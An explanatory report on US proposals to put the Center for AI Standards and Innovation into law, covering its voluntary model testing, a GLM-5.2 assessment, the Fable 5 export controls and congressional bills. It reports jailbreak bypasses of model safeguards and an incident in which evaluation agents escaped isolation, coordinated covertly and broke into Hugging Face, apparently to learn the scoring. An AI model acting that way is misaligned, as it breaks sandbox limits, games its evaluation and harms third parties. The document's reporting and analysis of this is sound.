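# Proposals to make the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation the statutory authority for frontier AI safety

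## What is CAISI, and what can it do today?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the US Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, by agreement with the companies that build them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's agency for measurement science, whose standards are mostly voluntary. CAISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot make a company submit a model, change it or withhold it from release. Since June 2026, OpenAI, members of Congress and others have proposed establishing the office in law. Some of the proposals would give it or a successor the main federal responsibility for the safety of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, and control of Congress was about to change.

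### From safety institute to standards center

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up inside NIST after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. According to NIST's August 2024 release *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute's job was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, chiefly by developing tests and guidelines.

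In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But CAISI stayed in NIST, and two people familiar with the office told the AI news site Transformer, for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that it has kept testing frontier models much as it did under Biden.

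Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons;
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the spread of foreign ones;
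- look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies;
- represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The last duty is an odd one for an office that some people now want to make a regulator. The list also leans toward competition and security. So do the five focus areas that NIST (2026) presented in March, which range from spreading AI through the US economy to protecting American AI from adversaries.

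NIST's current web page for the office, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists the six tasks almost word for word. The new name follows a presidential order to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", which Leong (2026) reported in September in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The page now has "SI" wherever the 2025 text had "AI". Some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) noted in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The summer 2026 proposals to put the office into law predate the change and use the name CAISI.

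### What the voluntary agreements allow

Companies give CAISI access to unreleased models voluntarily. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, each promising the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. They also agreed to joint research with the institute on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements. CAISI later renegotiated these agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

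Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

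A pre-deployment evaluation (a test before public release) is most useful when the developer cooperates. If a company refuses, CAISI can still test the publicly available product, or download the model if its weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public. But it can't test the model before release or use a version without safeguards. No law requires a developer to sign an agreement, and neither of NIST's two announcements includes a penalty, a deadline or a duty to delay a launch during testing.

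CAISI also cannot make a company act on its test results. It can give feedback, which may lead to what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements", but nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government has a legal duty to listen, as Transformer pointed out. CAISI can pass its findings to agencies with powers of their own. The Commerce Department, for example, put export controls on two Anthropic models in 2026, though CAISI had only a marginal part in that decision. CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation when the government buys AI. A company might lose a sale as a result, but this would not keep its model off the market.

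The White House has not filled the gap with requirements of its own. Its framework for testing models' hacking abilities is also voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.

### An evaluation in detail: GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the office produces. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. CAISI needed no agreement with Z.ai to assess it, and finished on July 8. Its staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. They first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set it up properly.

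They then ran nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. For comparison, they used American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, a configuration the public cannot get. One benchmark, ExploitBench, tests models on 41 real, recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points on a 16-step scale, from reproducing a crash to running any code on the target. Another, PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language and measures how many hidden tests the new version passes.

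| Benchmark (score in percent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
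| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All the models score so high in mathematics that the scores don't distinguish them. They differ more in hacking and on PortBench, a private software test whose tasks cannot have leaked into anyone's training data. The PortBench result matters for the case for independent testing. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it significantly below the older Opus 4.6. CAISI had found the same pattern in April with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which appeared to match the leading American models on benchmarks DeepSeek chose but trailed them on a suite CAISI had fixed in advance.

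CAISI combines many scores into one using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each test-taker together. On the resulting scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400), so a 400-point lead turns even odds into ten to one, or a success rate of about 91 percent. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025 overall and with Opus 4.6 of February 2026 in hacking. UK AISI, the British institute, ran its own tests and also found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks.

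CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse harmful requests. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, which CAISI tried with and without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which run for up to 300 turns and don't state a malicious purpose. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though that test measures willingness and detail, not accuracy. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it through text planted in emails, calendar entries or documents. CAISI treats its misuse results as a lower bound because anyone who runs an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals.

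The figures are careful but not exact. Two weeks after finishing this assessment, CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists an ExploitBench score of 24 percent for GLM-5.2, compared with 21.4 percent in the earlier document. A difference of that size doesn't matter in a research report, but it could matter a good deal if a law attached consequences to a particular score.

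The GLM-5.2 findings also didn't require anyone to act. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and CAISI assessed its hacking abilities on September 17. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the new model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's result for the previous model is consistent with their finding.

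CAISI still publishes some of its work, despite press reports that it has stopped. Transformer reported that the administration halted the release of CAISI's model assessments in June 2026. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the Associated Press wrote in November that the office no longer publishes its research. But NIST's list of the office's publications has entries from July through November, including the three assessments just described and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which opened draft guidance for public comment on November 24. "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives someone beyond what they could manage without it. Every model evaluation on the list since April 2026 concerns a Chinese system, and the public sees far less of what CAISI finds in the unreleased American models that the agreements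 cover.

### A secretary's program and an office in statute

The executive branch made all of these changes without a vote in Congress. A cabinet secretary rewrote the office's mission and had the company agreements renegotiated to fit it. The latest name followed a presidential order. Two former officials told the Associated Press that, in the autumn of 2026, the staff were asked to report informally to a White House office.

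This is possible because CAISI is a program with no law of its own. NIST's law covers measurement research and work with industry on voluntary standards, and a secretary can direct NIST to apply those general powers to AI. The next secretary can direct it to do something else. An office created by statute is harder to undo because Congress names it and lists its duties, and only another act of Congress can take them away. A power or duty set out in law this way is called statutory authority. A federal agency can bind a private company only as far as Congress has empowered it to, so Lutnick could not have made CAISI's tests compulsory by adding a line to his statement.

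Even after Congress creates an office by statute, a president may leave the director's post empty, and Congress may give the office almost no money. Congress funds programs in two steps. An authorization, usually part of the law that sets up a program, permits spending up to a stated sum. An appropriation, normally part of a yearly spending bill from a different committee, provides the money. CAISI receives $10 million a year in appropriations. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would authorize $20 million. If it became law, CAISI would still have $10 million a year until Congress changed the appropriation.

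### Four powers that Congress could grant

The proposals differ most in how much they would let CAISI do. Suppose CAISI found that an unreleased American model readily helped build software exploits in ten out of ten tasks, as it found with GLM-5.2. What could happen next would depend on which of four powers CAISI held.

1. Permanence and money. Congress writes the office and its present tasks into law and authorizes funds for them. Example: CAISI tells the developer about the exploit problem, as it could today, and no later secretary can close the team that found it.
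2. A right to test. The law obliges developers of certain models to submit them. Example: the developer must give CAISI the model 30 days before launch, and may launch on day 31 whatever the test has shown.
3. Power to make binding rules. The office sets requirements for all the developers whom the law covers, with penalties for a breach. Example: no company may offer a model with this level of hacking skill unless it checks who its users are, on pain of a fine.
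4. Power to stop a model. The office, or an official acting on its advice, can suspend or restrict one particular model. Example: the developer receives an order to keep this model offline until it has fixed the problem.

The powers are numbered roughly from least to most intrusive, but Congress need not grant them in that order or to one office. If the government had the power to stop models but no right to test them, it would have to wait for a leak or an accident before acting. A rule sets requirements for every developer in advance, while an order applies to one company, may take effect within hours, and rests on evidence that the company may dispute.

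Several proposals are hard to classify because their sponsors haven't settled the key wording. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) sets out OpenAI's position that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI for that purpose. This would give CAISI a right to test only if the law required companies to take part, and Lehane asked Congress to "carefully consider" what role CAISI should have. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would grant part of the third power. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire one of these auditors, but under the text that Transformer described, they could ignore its recommendations.

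## How did the government handle frontier models in 2026 without a statute?

CAISI had none of the four powers in the spring and summer of 2026, when the Trump administration had to decide what to do about models that could break into computer systems. Officials relied instead on export-control law, informal requests and their control over CAISI's staff. CAISI tested models throughout, but people outside the center made the decisions.

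### Mythos and the four-day director

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic chose not to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

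The government used no legal power here. Anthropic had briefed the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal networks, before the announcement, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA) got access to the model. CAISI also got access at some point and used Mythos Preview as a comparison in its July assessment of GLM-5.2.

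Two weeks after the announcement, Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as director of CAISI on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. This account comes from anonymous sources in the Washington Post, as summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). According to the same account, officials worried about his time at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models, and some senior White House figures had not heard about the appointment in advance. A Commerce Department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and had picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science.

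Whoever made the decision needed no special authority, because no statute gave CAISI's director a fixed term or limited the grounds for removal. Fall himself resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to MeriTalk.

### The missing web page and the June order

Within a week of announcing CAISI's May 5 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department took the announcement off its website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found the link dead on May 11. The link later led to CAISI's general page, and neither the department nor the White House explained the removal. The department does not seem to have restored the announcement, which was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI news in December. Deleting the page did not itself cancel the agreements, and CAISI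 went on testing American models.

At the time, officials were arguing about how strict federal testing should be. Trump declined to sign an executive order on the subject on May 21, as PBS reported, and signed one on June 2. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a voluntary review that works as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses it to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".
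2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building falls into that category.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Departments of the Treasury, Defense (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) lead the work. They must consult the Commerce Department through the director of NIST, but the order never mentions CAISI. The order covers only hacking, not the biological and chemical risks that are part of CAISI's job.

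As worded, the 30-day period ends when the company plans to share the model with outside partners, which may be weeks before the public can use it, though press reports described it as a review before public release. PBS reported that some in the industry had expected a longer review.

The order relies on the president's authority over the executive branch, so it instructs agencies and imposes no duty on companies. Trump added that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or permit to release a frontier model. Stanciuc reported that the White House completed the voluntary framework in August.

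### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Lutnick forced a new Anthropic model off the market. Anthropic had released two versions of it on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners for defensive work. A letter from Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use either version. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

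Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the shutdown barely reduced anyone's ability to hack. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, and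 the government has not published its own analysis.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell a single company that it needs a license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the two legal grounds he cited. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

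Neither fits well. Someone who uses Fable 5 from abroad receives answers to prompts, but never the model itself. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if BIS already had that power. The military-intelligence rule covers particular countries, but the letter applied to foreigners everywhere. Commerce might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this well by pointing out that the rules on sharing source code with foreigners in the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct source code from them. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that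 Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Accounts of who made the decision differ. Transformer described a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Amazon contacted Bessent with its worries, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), though he had no direct responsibility for testing AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress in July that the letter followed from "our evaluation of the risks" and not from a phone call, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision and said the law did not require such a review.

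CAISI does seem to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on the model's abilities. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied measurements and others decided how to respond. In Transformer's view, the measurements made little difference.

Bessent and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access. On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company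 to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His wording suggests licensing, though four weeks earlier the president had ruled out using his order to create a licensing system.

### GPT-5.6

The government intervened before OpenAI launched its next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, those of the national cyber director and the science adviser, wanted OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it. OpenAI agreed to the limit and opened a preview to about 20 companies on June 26, Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model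 under restrictions* (2026) reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model".

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light (*Scoop*, 2026), and OpenAI set the public launch for July 9. A White House official objected to the phrase "green light," saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was up to the companies.

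Officially, the delay involved no legal power. But OpenAI had just watched Commerce take a competitor's best models offline, so it had good reason to agree. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next company to come forward, Kessler testified that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### The halt to published assessments

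The June halt to CAISI's published assessments was to last while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again. He argued in his letter, included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), that public findings help American researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

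By the end of July the administration had lifted the halt for Chinese models, but it still has not lifted it for American ones. This is a change from 2024, when the office, under its old name, announced a joint pre-deployment test with its British counterpart. The Chinese assessments may also have become narrower. In August Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about reports that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship, although the president's AI plan had called for them (Khanna 2026).

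### The break-in at Hugging Face

The summer's most alarming incident came in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and California sued the company in November. Before the attack, Washington had worried mostly about hackers getting hold of a powerful model. Neither export controls nor pre-release reviews are designed to stop agents from doing damage themselves during a company's own tests. By September members of Congress were promoting bills on loss of control and compulsory "kill switches", as Roll Call's *AI threats confront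 a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported, though none had enough support to pass.

### Would a statute have led to better decisions?

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, concludes from the controls on Fable 5 that the United States urgently needs a law on frontier models. He objects that the government seemed surprised, used powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and gave the company no due process, but he does not claim that the controls themselves were a mistake.

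He is right to criticize the use of export law. It restricts access by nationality, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so a restriction on foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown. A better classifier eventually resolved the dispute. An official with the power to order specific repairs could have asked for one on June 12 and perhaps left the model running in the meantime. Requiring the government to give written reasons would also have helped, because Anthropic had to work out for itself which report had caused the alarm.

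It is much less clear that a statute would have improved the government's judgment of the danger. For example, compulsory testing might not have caught the problem before launch, because no tester can be sure of finding every jailbreak. Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and several private firms had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon still found a gap within days of the release.

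Lutnick cited a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, but he stretched it. A new law for CAISI would not by itself repeal that act, so a future secretary in a hurry could send the same kind of letter.

Discretion also has advantages. Lutnick acted three days after Fable 5's release, and if the flaw had been as serious as he feared, a month of hearings would have been too slow. GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public launch in 13 days, less than half the 30 days that the executive order allows for review. Officials could also ease the controls in stages, starting with companies that defend critical infrastructure. Trump made the most extreme version of the argument in September, when he wrote that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president. But Congress can preserve speed in a statute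 by letting an official act within hours and requiring the official to justify the decision within days.

The harder objection to a statute is that a White House can ignore its experts whatever the law says. A president who wanted Burns gone could probably have removed him from a statutory office too, unless Congress had given the director some legal protection from political pressure. Influence also depends on more than legal powers. Like CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, yet Transformer found that it seems to have more influence in its government than CAISI has in Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic both listed vulnerabilities that the British institute had found in their new models, but listed none found by CAISI.

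A statute could make it harder to overrule the experts quietly. Senator Josh Hawley, who has his own testing bill, told Roll Call that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally but wanted "a little more process around it". That process would have mattered on June 12 only if Congress had required a technical finding from CAISI before anyone could stop a model, and had kept Commerce from using export controls to get around the requirement. A president could still have rejected the finding, but only on the record.

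## What would change if Congress only made CAISI permanent?

The *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the most modest proposal, would give CAISI only the first of the four powers (permanence and money). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on June 18, six days after Lutnick's letter about Fable 5. The House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0, probably more easily because it would not require AI companies to do anything. The law would expire after five years, so it would not make CAISI permanent in the strict sense.

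### The center's duties

The committee replaced the whole text before approving it. Under the new version, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the commerce secretary would have 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" inside NIST, and three months to appoint its director. The director would have to:

- offer voluntary agreements to developers outside "foreign adversary" countries such as China, and test their systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
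- evaluate AI systems from both the United States and its adversaries;
- look for ways to protect AI systems against jailbreaks, tampering, data leaks and other attacks;
- help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and check whether companies adopt them;
- compare American progress in AI with that of adversaries.

CAISI already does most of this under Lutnick's 2025 instructions. The bill would make these tasks legal duties, so a secretary could no longer lawfully tell the center to stop evaluating American models and look only at Chinese ones. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the center's budget and goals, and on any capabilities relevant to national security that AI systems might soon acquire. But the bill sets no minimum number of evaluations, so a reluctant director could do very few.

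The director would also gain a seat in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the Executive Office of the President convenes, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. This might have mattered in the summer of 2026, when Trump's June order set up a federal review of frontier models without mentioning CAISI, and two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The director would have had a good claim to take part in both. The seat might not have helped with the Fable 5 decision, because Commerce sent its letter without a review by other departments and there may have been no meeting for the director to attend.

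NIST would have to define which systems the law covers within 180 days, based on "characteristics and capabilities" that matter for national or economic security. Several other bills use a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which is easy to check but could miss a smaller model that is good at hacking. A definition based on capabilities avoids this problem, but a developer may not know whether its model qualifies until someone tests it.

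At first, the definition of covered systems would have little effect beyond determining which developers could sign agreements and have the law protect what they share. NIST's power to set that definition would become important if a later law required developers of covered systems to submit to testing.

### What the center could not do

The bill gives the director no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The center would need a company's consent to publish information the company provides. The public could not obtain that information through a freedom-of-information request, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the company's related activities.

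Under the bill, the director "may" publish the center's evaluations but doesn't have to. So the bill would not have prevented the June 2026 halt to published assessments, and the administration could keep withholding its findings about American models. The secretary would choose the director, and the bill doesn't set a term of office or limit the grounds for dismissal. A director who wanted to publish against the secretary's wishes would have little protection.

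The bill's five-year limit also doesn't match its funding period. If Congress had passed the bill in December 2026, the law would have lapsed in December 2031, although the bill authorizes money through September 2032. After the lapse, CAISI could continue only at the secretary's discretion, as it does today.

### What the committee changed

The replacement text differs from the June 16 draft of the *AI Security and Innovation Act* in some ways that are more than technical, although the House Science Committee's record of the meeting describes the text as making "conforming and technical changes".

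| Subject | Draft of June 16 | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Covered frontier system" | "Covered artificial intelligence system" |
| Who defines them | NIST, through the center's director | NIST, in coordination with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and CISA |
| Who may sign agreements | Any entity able to develop or evaluate a covered system | The same, except entities located in a foreign adversary |
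| Standards | The center must publish them, after consulting AI developers | The center supports NIST's laboratories but has no duty to publish |
| Review of publications | No rule | NIST's internal review, where the director finds it practicable |
| Existing duties to report to governments | A clause leaves them unchanged | No such clause |

The replacement drops the word "frontier", so NIST could cover an older or smaller system if it had security implications. The deletion in the last row could matter more, because it affects how the limits on shared information would work alongside state law.

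The committee then adopted three amendments, which cover standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), research on how models reach their outputs, and trends in AI research that AI systems conduct by themselves. The last is a sensible addition because a developer could make rapid progress this way internally, long before it had a product to release. Members withdrew four other amendments, including one that would have added child safety assessments and two from Obernolte that would have raised the center's budget and removed its cap on expert hires.

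Obernolte expected to settle the budget before the full House voted, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted that vote before the current Congress ended, according to her office. But in early August the bill tracker Modern Action still listed the committee's approval as the latest action, and the bill had not become law by early December. Democrats take over the majority in January, as Dille (2026) noted in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. If the bill has not passed by then, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

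### Earlier attempts

Congress came close to authorizing the office in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act that year with one more senator from each party. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it, and supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill. They failed after a few Republicans objected, including Ted Cruz, who now chairs that committee, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026).

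The House bill's more direct predecessor is the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*, which Obernolte introduced with Democrat Ted Lieu and others. The 2024 bill would have added a center, with no power to regulate and a six-year limit, to the same part of the same law. The Science Committee approved that bill too, and it also went no further.

The 2024 House bill used the word "safety" more than a dozen times, while the 2026 replacement text doesn't use it at all. The older bill also protected the center's scientific work more strongly, by requiring confidential and anonymous ways for staff, outside researchers and members of the public to report violations of scientific-integrity rules. These would help an employee who thought an official was suppressing a test result. The only such protection in the 2026 text is the requirement that publications go through NIST's internal review.

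Cantwell and Young reintroduced their own bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, in February 2026. Senator Todd Young's office says the new version reflects Trump's AI plan and Commerce's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the center (*Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill puts more weight on voluntary standards than the House bill does. Only the company and the center could see material that the company marked as confidential, though the center could share combined, anonymized findings. The House bill doesn't limit who in government may see such material, and it would make helping companies and federal agencies exchange information about risks one of the center's jobs.

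Congress could also pass these provisions as part of a larger bill. Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act incorporates text from the Senate bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### If a company refused testing

Suppose that in July 2026 an American company had finished a model about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, planned to release it to everyone in August, and refused to let CAISI test it first.

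Under the law as it stood, CAISI could have asked again. If the company still refused, CAISI would have had to wait until August and test the public version with its safeguards on.

If the House bill had been law, the director could have offered the company a formal agreement with legal protection for its secrets. The company could have declined without penalty. The director could then have warned the National Security Council that a powerful model was about to come out untested, and raised the issue at White House meetings on AI. After the release, CAISI could have tested the public version, just as it could without the bill. It could probably have published the results without the company's permission, because the limits on publication apply to information a company provides.

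The company would therefore have had slightly more reason to cooperate, but the model could still have been released on the same day with the same safeguards. To delay it, officials would still have needed the informal pressure or export controls they used in June.

### The case for a modest law

Supporters can point to the office's changes of name and mission since 2025 as a reason to make it permanent. Obernolte's plan to write it into law builds on recommendations from a bipartisan House task force that he co-led, according to MeriTalk. Testing especially benefits from stability. CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models are useful partly because its staff run the same tests on one model after another, which they can't do if each secretary gives them a different job.

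A law should also help with recruitment. A researcher who leaves an AI company for CAISI today joins an office that a secretary could close with a memo. The bill would keep the office open for at least five years and let the secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the usual civil-service rules on appointments and pay. But it would not guarantee those experts job security, and it would not have stopped the White House from pushing Collin Burns out after four days.

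Companies might share more with an office that cannot punish them. A developer takes a risk when it hands over a model without safeguards or describes a weakness it has not fixed. That risk is easier to accept if no regulator can use the information against the developer. AI companies seem to like the arrangement. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the bill's endorsers. But five companies had signed voluntary agreements by May 2026 without any such law, so they did not need that protection to take part. It could still affect how much they tell CAISI.

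People who wanted much tougher rules also supported the 2024 bill. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought that companies training billion-dollar models should have to use safety benchmarks. The group argued in *CAIP Welcomes Useful AI Bills From House SS&T Committee* that better benchmarks would "remove a common objection to mandatory safety audits". This seems right, because it is hard to write a sensible testing requirement before anyone knows how to run the tests. A stable CAISI could work out how to run them while Congress argues about the rest.

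### Could the bill weaken other regulators?

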